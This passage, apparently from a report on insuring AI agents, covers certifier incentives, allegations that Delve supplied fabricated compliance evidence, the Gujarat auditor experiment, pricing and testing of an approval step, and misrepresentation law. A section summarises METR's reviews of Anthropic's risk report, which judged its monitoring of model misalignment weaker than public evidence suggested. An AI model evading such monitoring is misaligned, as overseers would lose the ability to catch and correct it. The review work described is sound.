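The strength of the reply depends on how much of those losses AIUC bears. In many specialist lines of insurance, the company that designs and sells a policy is a managing general agent, which earns commission while a separate insurer pays the claims. AIUC's statement of interest to the Financial Stability Board discloses that it gains from the spread of third-party assurance, but mentions neither its insurance business nor an insurer that backs it. AIUC had $15 million in funding at its July 2025 launch, according to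 Mindgard. A single claim at the $50 million limit that CSIS reported would be more than three times that sum, so another company's capital probably backs most of the cover. Neither the statement nor the funding figure establishes AIUC's share of each loss.

Making an agency bear even a small share of the losses could be enough to make certifying a faulty control unprofitable. Suppose an agency sells the retailer a policy for $150,000, believing that the retailer's approval step works, and keeps a fifth, or $30,000, as commission. The step catches nothing, and insured losses average $833,000 a year. If the agency bears none of the losses, it keeps its $30,000, though it may lose the insurer's business later. Bearing a tenth of them would cost it an average of $83,000, leaving it $53,000 worse off for having certified the step.

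The policy names the insurer that has to pay, and the contract between that insurer and AIUC would show whether AIUC shares in losses or only earns commission. An underwriter at another company may not be able to see that contract but can ask AIUC about its terms. If AIUC declines to answer, the underwriter should judge the certificate by its tests alone.

### The allegations against Delve

A certificate also depends on an auditor who actually examines the evidence. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies get SOC 2 reports and similar documents. Investors valued it at $300 million in July 2025. In *Delve*, published in March 2026, a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of supplying fake compliance.

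DeepDelver alleges that the software offered clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, three invented security incidents for a practice exercise and ten standard risks for a risk assessment. Clients only had to click "accept". A client could also publish a page describing its security before it had done any work, and DeepDelver writes that more than half of the measures on its own company's page did not exist. DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions and the auditors signed them. Accounting rules require auditors to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions, because a company that helps to set up controls can't give an independent opinion on them.

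The evidence came partly from a leaked spreadsheet of reports. Analytics Drift summarises the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8 percent identical, down to the same grammatical errors. According to Inc., Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarity to standard industry templates. Templates could explain much of the shared wording, since every SOC 2 report contains standard paragraphs, but they are a poor explanation for identical descriptions of what an auditor tested and found at companies with different systems.

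Infinity Compliance reports that Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, ended their relationship, and that Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Several named clients announced they were moving to rivals. In April, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering clients free new audits and penetration tests. Its co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, but Delve maintained that its document templates were only starting points.

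Those are business decisions and a partial admission, not findings by a court or regulator. They show that Delve considered some of its auditors inadequate, but they don't establish that it invented evidence or wrote auditors' conclusions. An underwriter holding a report from a Delve client should ask for a fresh audit, and can do so without deciding who is right.

According to DeepDelver, their company knew that the ready-made policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because it had no time to rewrite them. A client that does this shares the blame for its certificate. If the company had sent those policies to an insurer, it might have faced the same kind of dispute as International Control Services.

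Delve's price could have been a warning. DeepDelver says the company's offer for a SOC 2 report fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. At $150 an hour, the test alone would cost $30,000. An underwriter who learns what an applicant paid can compare it with the likely cost of the work.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Delve's clients, like most companies that seek a certificate, chose and paid their own auditors. The best evidence on how this affects an auditor's honesty comes from audits of factory pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, in western India, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire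 an outside auditor each year, and each plant picked its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, one of which kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund, with a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Soon afterwards, engineers visited a random sample of plants and remeasured the same chimneys and waste pipes. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

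Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't.

Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. This makes it hard to blame the old results on incompetence or a few dishonest people. Pollution at the plants under the new rules also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, mainly because the worst polluters cleaned up. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator added random assignment of auditors to its rules.

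The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. An insurer that copied only the cheapest part might see much less improvement. A plant also had to accept its assigned auditor, whereas the retailer can switch to an insurer that lets it choose its own.

### What an insurer could copy

Random assignment of auditors is the easiest part to copy. An insurer can keep a panel of qualified auditors and draw one at random for each applicant, excluding any that has advised that applicant. Even if only five firms on the panel know how to test an AI agent, drawing one of them at random keeps the applicant from shopping around for the most lenient.

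The insurer can also pay the auditor and recover the fee through the premium. The retailer still bears the cost, but it can't withhold payment over an unwelcome result or promise the auditor next year's work. An auditor who depends on the insurer may instead favor the insurer, particularly after a loss, when finding a false statement in the application would save the insurer money. Long contracts that don't depend on audit results would help, as would letting the retailer request a second auditor.

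Repeat checks are the step insurers are most likely to skip, because they look like paying twice for the same work. At $10,000 per inspection, repeating one audit in ten would add an average of $1,000 per policy. If three in ten of an auditor's passes were undeserved, ten random rechecks of those passes would catch at least one undeserved pass about 97 percent of the time. Two rechecks would catch one only about half the time, so small insurers that use the same auditors would learn much more by pooling their results.

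Rewarding auditors for accuracy is harder when they test people than when they measure chimney emissions. An auditor might report that the retailer's approver caught 18 of 20 planted requests, and a second tester might report 14 of 20 a month later. Both could be honest, since a difference of that size could easily be chance. If the second tester reported only 6 of 20, the insurer would have good reason to investigate, though the approver could have changed in the meantime. Rewards for accuracy work better for checks of settings, logs and refund counts, because two honest auditors who look at the same month should get the same result.

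### Compulsory insurance instead of chosen verifiers

Legislators are considering similar arrangements for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, argues against proposals for the government to license private verifiers that compete to certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers, which would also report to federal overseers. A Connecticut law enacted in 2026 sets up a pilot programme with up to five verifiers. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, failed.

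Under these plans, the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier, as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. A licence sets a minimum standard, but verifiers that meet it can still compete for clients by going easy on developers. The legal benefits of a certificate add to this pressure. In Connecticut, a certificate would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability, and the easiest certificate to obtain might help almost as much as the strictest.

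AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the company judging the risk has to pay for the damage if it misses a dangerous flaw. This would fix a real defect, since a verifier has already collected its fee by the time a flaw it missed causes damage.

However, the developer would still choose the insurer and pay the premium. Most cyber insurers relied on questionnaires even though they also had money at stake. Compulsory cover would stop a developer from going without insurance, but the developer could still look for the insurer that asks the fewest questions. The remedy works best for losses that are frequent enough for insurers to learn from and small enough for them to pay. If a failure caused $2 billion of harm under a policy with a $50 million limit, the insurer would bear 2.5 percent of it and would have little reason to spend money to prevent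 the rest.

An insurer may also end up hiring the same verifiers to get its information. The proposal could still work if the insurer drew a licensed verifier at random, paid it and rechecked some of its work. This would combine the insurer's stake in the result with most of the Gujarat design. A public authority would still have to set minimum requirements for failures whose losses could exceed any policy limit, because no private insurer bears enough of the loss.

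### What METR learned from unpublished material

An independent auditor may still see only what the company decides to show. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models. The report has a public version and a longer internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight".

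Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though this did not change their overall conclusion. An underwriter who had read only the public version might have given a discount for monitoring that did little to reduce the risk, and would have been unprepared when more capable models arrived.

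METR had wider access for a second review, published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low and found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

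*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's report said about how much AI had sped up the company's research. The public version said that AI had made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. The public sentence wasn't plainly false, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two. An applicant's summary of an audit can mislead in the same way, for example by reporting that a control "met the 80 percent target" when the result was 81 percent on a small sample.

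As a condition of access, Anthropic could veto or redact the October review, but it made no redactions. The November review was accompanied by a wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from that study, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions were made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where evidence is missing even though they can't check it.

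METR took no payment from Anthropic, so it did not have the kind of fee that biased auditors in Gujarat, although it did receive free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and a company that disliked a review could give it less access next time. An insurer is in a better position because it can make access a condition of cover.

METR's handling of changes to its reviews is also worth copying. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. An underwriter who sees only the final version of an audit may not know that the first draft described a serious failure. Even if the failure has been fixed, knowing how long it lasted and who noticed it helps the underwriter judge the company.

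### A checklist for reading a certificate

An underwriter can answer the first three questions in a few minutes, and a bad answer to any of them may make the others unnecessary. The later questions require the full report and usually a call to the auditor.

1. **Whose certificate is it?** A vendor's certificate covers the vendor's product. The retailer's own thresholds, exceptions and approvers need separate evidence.
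2. **Which agent did the auditor examine?** Compare the model version, tools, data and permissions in the report with those in use today.
3. **Which dates does it cover?** Find the period tested and the latest retest, then ask what has changed since. Treat a bridge letter as the company's own statement.
4. **What did the auditor do for the controls that affect the price?** "Read the policy" shows that a policy exists. "Inspected the settings" is evidence of design, and only tests or records from daily use are evidence of operation.
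5. **Where did the samples come from?** A list of completed approvals can't reveal actions that nobody approved.
6. **Which optional controls did the company leave out?** For AIUC-1, ask about human approval, human review and protection against altered logs.
7. **What went wrong during the audit?** Ask for failed tests, repairs, retests and earlier drafts. A complex system with no exceptions at all deserves a closer look.
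8. **Who chose and paid the auditor?** Find out whether the company changed auditors recently, and whether anyone who tested the controls had also helped to build them.
9. **Who loses money if the certificate is wrong?** If the certifier claims that losses keep it careful, ask what share of each claim it pays.
10. **What has the company withheld?** Ask for the complete report, or at least a list of the missing parts and whether the conclusions depend on them.
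11. **Is the evidence real?** Confirm the report directly with the audit firm and check the firm's licence. Then pick one event from the file, such as a board meeting on 12 March, and ask somebody who attended what the board decided.

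## Setting price and policy terms by what was tested

Testing the retailer's approval step is useful to the insurer only if the result changes the price or the terms. In cyber insurance, better evidence often changes neither. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) summarises Dingchen Ning's study of policies that a large US broker sold between 2019 and 2022. Insurers relied mostly on applicants' own answers to decide whom to cover. Security scores from outside vendors may predict claims better, but they made no meaningful difference to premiums. Some insurers may have had no access to the scores, or no reason yet to trust them. Insurers limited their risk mainly by capping payouts, which does not reward careful customers.

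Where discounts exist, they can be too small to matter. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* draws on 26 pricing schemes from insurers' filings in California. Under one, an information firm with $40 million in revenue would pay $3,630 for data-breach cover. The underwriter could choose to reduce that by up to 25 percent, or about $900, but running a firewall would cost the firm $2,960.

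### The insurer's price for the retailer

The insurer pays five-sixths of each loss, so its expected annual cost is

$833,000 × (1 − catch rate).

This comes to about $83,000 if the approver catches 90 percent of dangerous requests and about $720,000 if it catches 13.6 percent, before expenses and profit. An insurer that accepts a claimed rate of 90 percent when the true rate is 13.6 percent undercharges by about $637,000 a year.

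Suppose 40 percent of similar applicants overstate their approval step in this way and the rest describe it accurately. An insurer that accepts every description as true loses an average of 0.4 × $637,000, or about $255,000, per application. Perfect detection would be worth that much, because the insurer could charge each overstater the right price or turn it away.

The insurer could instead charge everyone the average cost of $338,000. Each careful applicant would overpay by $255,000, and some would buy elsewhere or go uninsured. Overstaters would then make up a larger share of the applicants who remained, which would push the price up again. Economists call this adverse selection. If every careful applicant left, the price would reach $720,000.

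A better approach is to quote everyone $720,000 and let any applicant earn a lower price by passing a test. Applicants then have a reason to volunteer unless they know that their approval step is a formality. Laszka, Panaousis and Grossklags (2018), in *Cyber-Insurance as a Signaling Game*, consider clients who may understand their own security well and hide its faults, but many applicants won't know whether their approval step works. The retailer's managers may believe that their approver catches nearly everything, in which case they will volunteer and fail.

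The discount for passing has to be large. As calculated earlier, the retailer needs at least $153,000 to choose the working version over the paper one. A discount of $200,000 would be enough for that, but the retailer would still pay $520,000 for cover that pays out $83,000 in an average year, and it would probably cancel. With a discount of $600,000, the retailer would pay $120,000. This premium would cover the expected claims and a $20,000 testing programme, and leave about $17,000 for expenses and profit. As with audits, the insurer should pay for the tests and recover the cost through the premium.

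### When to test everyone, a sample or nobody

For any applicant, the value of perfect detection is

share who overstate × insurer's share of losses × annual losses without a control × overstatement of the catch rate.

For the retailer's group, this is 0.4 × 5/6 × $1 million × 0.764, or about $255,000. For a firm a hundredth the size, it is about $2,500. The cost of a test shrinks much less, because a tester still has to understand the agent and write realistic requests. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* found quotes from $5,000 to $100,000 for a security audit. If $20,000 buys a year of planted requests, a timed log alert and a check of the settings, testing everyone is worthwhile when each firm's expected losses are at least about a thirteenth of the retailer's.

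Testing a random sample can cost less and achieve nearly as much if the threat of a test makes applicants improve. Suppose the insurer gives the $600,000 discount to everyone who claims a working approval step, then tests some of them and takes the discount back from those who fail. The paper version saves the retailer $153,000, and a test would cost it $600,000. The retailer does better with the working version if

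chance of a test × $600,000 > $153,000,

which means a chance above about 25 percent. Testing one customer in three would leave some margin. A smaller discount would require more tests, because customers would have less to lose.

The table compares the insurer's average gain per application under these methods. The assumptions are that discounts and control costs are smaller for smaller firms, and that telemetry costs $500 per customer and finds half of the overstatements. Telemetry could find a changed threshold or a bypassed approval step, but it would miss an approver who clicks without reading.

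| Method | Retailer | A tenth the size | A hundredth the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | $235,000 | $5,500 | −$17,500 |
| Test a random third, and overstaters improve | $248,000 | $18,800 | −$4,100 |
| Test a random third, and nobody improves | $78,000 | $1,800 | −$5,800 |
| Telemetry only | $127,000 | $12,200 | $800 |

For the retailer, the insurer should test everyone. Sampling saves at most $13,000 per application and could forgo $157,000 if the threat doesn't work. For the firm a tenth the size, a random sample is best if customers take the threat seriously; otherwise, telemetry is best. For the smallest firm, only telemetry or simple rules that need little checking are worthwhile. Even if a warning sign doubled the firm's chance of having overstated, a full test would be worth only about $5,000.

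Customers may doubt the threat with good reason, because once it works, the tests find almost nothing and the insurer is tempted to save $20,000 by skipping the next one. *Costly risk verification without commitment in competitive insurance markets* (Picard, 2009) analyses this problem for insurers that check customers after a claim and can't commit to doing so in advance. An insurer that tests during the policy can commit by paying an outside firm in advance for a fixed number of tests and letting that firm choose customers at random.

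### What policy terms do about a gap

A test result can go out of date, so the policy also has to deal with gaps that appear later. The usual terms differ in when a gap comes to light and who pays for it.

| Term | When the gap comes to light | Who bears the loss | What the insured has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that a control stays in place | Usually after a claim | The insured, if the breach defeats the claim | Keep the control, or at least proof of it |
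| Exclusion for losses due to a missing control | After a claim | The insured, for those losses only | Keep the control and dispute the cause of any loss |
| Rescission | After a claim | The insured, for every loss under the policy | Answer carefully, or avoid learning the truth |
| Higher retention, the part of each loss that the insured bears | Possibly never | Both, with a larger share for the insured | Improve whatever reduces losses, or buy less cover |
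| Discount earned during the policy | At the next test | Mostly the insurer, which keeps the discount | Perform well on the test |
| Mid-term check | Within days or months | Mostly the insurer until the check, then as agreed | Report changes and repair them |

An exclusion can apply to much more than one missing control. After a 2013 data breach, the hospital operator Cottage Health paid $4.125 million to settle a lawsuit by patients. Its insurer, Columbia, refused to cover the breach, citing an exclusion for failure "to continuously implement the procedures and risk controls identified" in the application, according to Inside Privacy, whose writers represent policyholders. Columbia also tried to void the whole policy. Under such wording, the retailer would have to maintain every control it described on the form for the whole year, so it would have good reason to describe as few as possible.

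An insurer can set a higher retention without running a test or arguing about the cause of a loss. If the retailer bore half of each loss instead of a sixth, replacing the paper version with the working one would save it $382,000 a year in losses for an extra $280,000 in costs. An insurer could start the retailer at half and reduce its share to a sixth after a successful test. But a firm that can't afford to bear half of a large loss would have much less reason to buy insurance on those terms.

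Discounts earned during the policy are rare. Traditional cyber policies can lower a premium only when the insurer first underwrites the risk or renews the policy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025). The report suggests combining security services and insurance in one package, with rebates for good practice during the policy. The retailer could pay its $720,000 in quarterly instalments of $180,000 and get $150,000 back after each successful test, so it would never have to lend the insurer the whole $600,000.

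Mid-term checks are worth most when settings change often. The retailer's change to its refund threshold in March raised the insurer's expected cost by about $25,000 a month. If one customer in five makes such a change during the year, and it goes unnoticed until renewal, the gap lasts six months on average and costs the insurer $30,000 per policy, averaged across all policies. Quarterly checks would reduce that to about $7,500. The three extra checks would cost $4,500 per policy, at $1,500 each, and save $22,500. A daily comparison of the live threshold with the signed answer would save more. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations* reports that Japan already has monitoring requirements for cyber insurance, and predicted that the dispute between Travelers and International Control Services would push more insurers toward such requirements.

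The insurer and the retailer also need to agree on what happens after a failed mid-term check. If the insurer can cancel the policy over the first bad result, the retailer will resist being checked. Under a fairer term, the insurer would give the retailer 30 days to repair the control, with a higher retention during that time, and restore the old terms when a new test shows the repair worked.

### The case for checking after a claim

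Insurers have a respectable argument for waiting until after a loss to investigate. Investigating every applicant can be expensive, and Chandler explains in *Insurance Regulation* that legal penalties for false statements may be a cheaper way to get the truth. The applicant describes its own risk, gets a lower price if the description is favourable, and loses its cover if the insurer later proves the description false. This way, honest customers don't have to pay for inspections of people who never claim.

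An investigator who looks into claims will also mostly be looking into overstaters. In the retailer's group, an overstater has about 4.3 incidents a year and a careful firm has 0.5, so overstaters account for about 85 percent of the incidents even though they are only 40 percent of the firms. A $5,000 investigation of a $170,000 claim pays for itself if it has more than a 3 percent chance of defeating the claim. A $100,000 investigation of the same claim would need a 59 percent chance.

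Insurers seem to have used this method less than the argument suggests. In 2019, *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* found only one public case of an insurer refusing a cyber claim over security practices, the Cottage Health dispute. It inferred that most insurers never checked, although insurers may have settled other refusals privately. In the paper's model, an insurer does best to check some claims at random when it suspects enough of its customers, but the model assumes that audits never make mistakes.

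The threat of losing cover deters people who know their answer is false. The officer who signs the retailer's application doesn't know the catch rate, because nobody has measured it. A severe penalty might persuade the officer to commission a test, but it might equally persuade the retailer's lawyers to keep the answer vague and the catch rate unmeasured.

The wait for a claim can also be long. If the approver caught 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, the retailer would have its first incident after about 12 weeks on average, but a firm that faced one dangerous request every five years would wait almost six years. By then the firm might have paid six premiums for cover it could not rely on, and the insurer would have learned nothing about the firm's approval step.

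Refusing a claim shifts the loss to the retailer without reducing it, and customers whose data the agent exposed may go unpaid if the retailer can't afford to compensate them. In a 2008 health insurance case quoted by Haffner Law, a California court called it "patently unfair" for an insurer to postpone its questions until after a claim, because by then the policyholder could no longer buy other cover for the loss.

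Insurers can also be tempted to look for minor faults so they can refuse claims, a practice that Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) model. They find that customers get full cover and the nitpicking disappears if insurers can credibly commit to how they will treat such faults. Without that commitment, customers get only partial cover and are worse off. Barnes (2010), in *Against Insurance Recission*, writes that insurers refuse to pay customers who made innocent mistakes and suffered losses, but keep the premiums of those who made the same mistakes and never claimed. This matters most where claims are rare, because most customers who made such mistakes then get through the year without a loss.

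Checks after a claim are still useful against deliberate lies, which a customer may be able to hide from a test. An insurer can keep these checks for that purpose and deal with honest mistakes during the policy.

### What the law does with a false answer

The penalty for a careless false statement varies widely between countries. *Optimal Rules of Negligent Misrepresentation in Insurance Contract Law* (Lando, 2016) compares the main rules using the example of a life insurance customer who fails to mention emotional problems that would have raised the premium from 4 to 6 for 100 of cover. The table applies the same rules to the retailer, which paid a premium of $83,000 when the right premium was $720,000 and then claimed $167,000 for one incident.

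| Rule for careless misstatements | Lando's life policy | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Rescission | Nothing, but the insurer returns the premium of 4 | Nothing, but the insurer returns $83,000 |
| Payment depends on the cause | Nothing if the problems contributed to the death, otherwise 100 | Nothing if the weak approval step contributed to the loss, otherwise $167,000 |
| Proportionate reduction | 67 | $19,000 |
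| Deduction of the unpaid premium | 98 | Nothing, because the unpaid premium exceeds the claim |
| No reduction, as in Germany | 100 | $167,000 |

Proportionate reduction looks lenient in Lando's example, where the true premium was 50% higher than the premium paid. It is severe for the retailer, whose true premium was almost nine times what it paid. Deducting the unpaid premium from the claim costs Lando's customer almost nothing and costs the retailer the whole claim. A rule that depends on the cause of the loss would be hard to apply, because even the approver described on the form would have missed about one in nine of the requests that got through, and nobody could tell which ones.

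Economists have tended to favour strict rules because these discourage overstatement. Lando argues that milder rules can work better when customers make honest mistakes and checking is cheap, since the insurer can then check often and punish lightly. An insurer that can't commit to a level of checking may also investigate too much after a claim if the rule is strict. Telemetry makes some checks of AI agents very cheap, which strengthens the case for mild penalties. Measuring an approver's attention remains expensive, so the case is weaker there.

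US states differ on what an insurer must prove to rescind a policy. Most require the insurer to show that the false or missing information was material, meaning it could have affected the price or the decision to insure, and that the insurer relied on it. Miller Nash's *When the Application is the Risk (of Rescission)* explains that some states also require proof that the applicant meant to deceive. Many require the insurer to have made the application part of the policy, usually by attaching it, and others require the insurer to refund the premiums before seeking rescission.

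Virginia doesn't require intent. In a 2024 case under its law, a federal appeals court held that an insurer could rescind a clinic's policy because the clinic had answered an unqualified "no" to a question about investigations of its staff while knowing that regulators had looked into one employee. Under that approach, the retailer could lose its policy over an answer its officer believed. In a state that requires intent, the insurer would have to prove the officer knew about the low catch rate, which would be very hard if nobody had measured it.

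An underwriter can prepare for these disputes by recording, before selling the policy, what the price would be at several catch rates. In September 2025 a federal court in Illinois allowed the insurer Berkley to rescind a policy because the customer had not disclosed a tax audit at renewal. According to Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled To Rescission Of Policy Based On Material Misrepresentations* (2025), the underwriter's general statement that he had relied on the form did not prove that the audit was material, though testimony that Berkley would have refused the application or charged more could have done so. The court nonetheless decided that any reasonable person would at least have reconsidered the premium. A dated price list would give an insurer better evidence than an underwriter's memory and protect the retailer from a price invented after the loss.

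The same list would matter in the UK, where the law for business policies depends on what the insurer would have done with accurate information. Schedule 1 of the Insurance Act 2015, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, lets an insurer refuse all claims and keep the premium if the breach was deliberate or reckless. For other breaches, an insurer that would never have sold the policy can refuse all claims but must return the premium. If it would have used different terms, those terms apply at its request. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the claim to

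premium charged ÷ higher premium,

which for the retailer is about 12 percent. The risk managers' association Airmic offers a sample clause that lets the customer pay the missing premium instead. That would help with a small mistake, but the retailer would have to pay $637,000 to recover $167,000, so it would do so only after several large losses.

Section 10 of the UK's *Insurance Act 2015* also softens the effect of breaking a warranty, which is a promise in the policy that something is true or that the insured will do something. A breach generally suspends cover only until the insured fixes it. If the retailer had promised to keep its threshold at $500, raised it in March and restored it in June, the insurer would not have to pay for a fraud in April but would have to pay for one in July, unless the July loss resulted from something that happened during the breach.

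Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* covers terms that reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer can't rely on a breach if the insured shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. Suppose the retailer broke a promise that somebody would answer log alerts within an hour. It could still recover for a bulk refund that went out in one second and couldn't be reversed, but probably not for a fraud that built up over ten hours.

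Customers shouldn't rely too heavily on these protections. HSF Kramer reports that MOK v Argo, a 2024 dispute over contaminated fuel, was the first case to consider section 11, and that the judge did so only in comments not needed for the decision. The judge upheld the insurers' right to reject the claim even for a merely technical breach, according to Kennedys' *Warranties work*. Mondaq describes another case in which the policy expressly labelled certain duties as conditions precedent, which the insured must meet before the insurer has to pay. The insured had neither met them nor repaired the breach, and the Court of Appeal found that neither section helped.

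### Naming a control or a result

An insurer can require a particular control or a particular level of performance. A clause that names the control might read:

> An employee of the insured must approve every refund above $500 before the AI agent issues it. The insurer will not pay for a loss from a refund that no employee approved.

A clause that names the result might read:

> Each quarter, a tester whom the insurer appoints and pays will plant 25 dangerous requests and 25 harmless but unusual ones among the AI agent's actions. If the insured's safeguards, human or automated, stop at least 20 of the dangerous requests and no more than five of the harmless ones before they take effect, the insurer will refund $150,000 of the premium. Both sides will agree on the kinds of danger before the policy starts. Either side may request one repeat test by a different tester.

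| Event | Named control | Named result |
|---|---|---|
| The approver clicks through every request | The retailer complies, and the insurer pays for the losses | The retailer almost certainly loses the refund |
| An automated check that works better replaces the approver | The retailer loses its cover for those refunds | The retailer can still earn the refund |
| A fraudster uses a method that nobody tested | The insurer pays if an employee approved the refund | The insurer pays, and may already have given a refund of premium |
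| The two sides disagree about compliance | They compare payment and approval records | They examine the test or repeat it |

The clause about employees could keep the retailer using the weaker safeguard. If a classifier stopped 89 percent of dangerous refunds, as one did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, replacing the approver with it would reduce the insurer's expected cost from $720,000 to about $92,000. But the retailer would lose its cover for making the change. Section 11 might not protect a British retailer, because the retailer would have to show that a person could not have caught the request the classifier missed.

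Named controls can also be hard to define. In Vlastos v. Sumitomo, a 1983 US case reprinted with Chandler's essay, a fire policy stated that the third floor of a building "is occupied as Janitor's residence". After a fire, the insurers refused to pay because a massage parlour had used part of that floor. The appeals court found the wording ambiguous and read it in the owner's favour, so a janitor living on some part of the floor was enough. Both sides also agreed that the wording described the floor only on the day the policy was issued. "A person approves refunds" could raise similar questions about whether a glance at a list counts as approval, and whether the insured is promising to keep a person in that role after the policy is issued.

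The clause about results avoids some of these problems but depends on a fair test. An approver who catches 90 percent of dangerous requests would stop at least 20 of 25 about 97 percent of the time. One who catches 70 percent would do so about 19 percent of the time, and one who catches 13.6 percent almost never would. Even a careful retailer would lose $150,000 by bad luck about once in 30 tests, so the clause allows a repeat.

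Requiring named controls works well for safeguards that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as sending refunds only to the card used for the purchase, and for small firms that can't justify a $20,000 test. In other cases, an insurer can combine the two approaches by requiring human approval by default and letting the insured replace it with any safeguard that performs at least as well in an agreed test.

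### When the insured prepares for the test

Once $600,000 a year depends on catching planted requests, the retailer will put effort into catching them. It might hire a second approver, improve the screen or give the approver more time, which would also stop some real fraud. It could also raise the score without reducing losses by teaching the approver what last quarter's planted requests looked like or giving the best employee the shifts when a test seems likely.

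The retailer could also change which requests reach the approver. If it raised the threshold from $500 to $5,000, the approver would have fewer requests to read and might catch a larger share of the fraudulent ones, but smaller frauds would pass without review. The clause above guards against this by requiring planted requests among all of the agent's actions, including those below the threshold.

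A fixed pass mark makes cheating more tempting. If an approver earns $150,000 for stopping 20 dangerous requests but nothing for stopping 19, a single leaked request could be worth $150,000. The insurer could instead pay in proportion to the catch rate above 13.6 percent, reaching $600,000 a year at 90 percent. One more catch in a quarter would then earn about $7,900, which is close to what the insurer saves if the extra catch reflects a real improvement.

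The tester should replace the planted requests every quarter and include some unlike any in earlier rounds. If the approver stops 24 of 25 familiar requests but only 12 of 25 new ones, the insurer should base the discount on the result for the new ones. The insurer also has an incentive to cheat, because harder tests mean smaller refunds. The insurer and the customer can limit this by agreeing in advance on the kinds of danger to test and by letting an independent tester set the difficulty.

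Claims provide a check that the retailer can't rehearse for. If its true catch rate were 90 percent, it would have three or more incidents in a year only about 1 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent of the time if the rate were 13.6 percent. A third incident within a year should therefore lead to a new test with different requests, even if the retailer passed the last one easily.

For firms with fewer incidents, the insurer has to combine results from many policies. If 100 firms each face one dangerous request every five years, the group faces about 20 a year. With a tested catch rate of 90 percent, the group should have about two losses a year. Eight losses would suggest a true rate nearer 60 percent, and the insurer could reduce the credit for that test across the group at renewal.

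The extra losses might also mean that fraudsters had become more active. The insurer can check by comparing the tested firms with similar customers that didn't take the test. If losses rose by the same proportion in both groups, the test may still be sound, but if they rose only among the tested firms, the insurer has been giving discounts for good scores that don't reflect lower risk. This comparison requires incident reports from every customer, including losses too small to claim, and customers will report more readily if an honest report doesn't by itself raise their premium.
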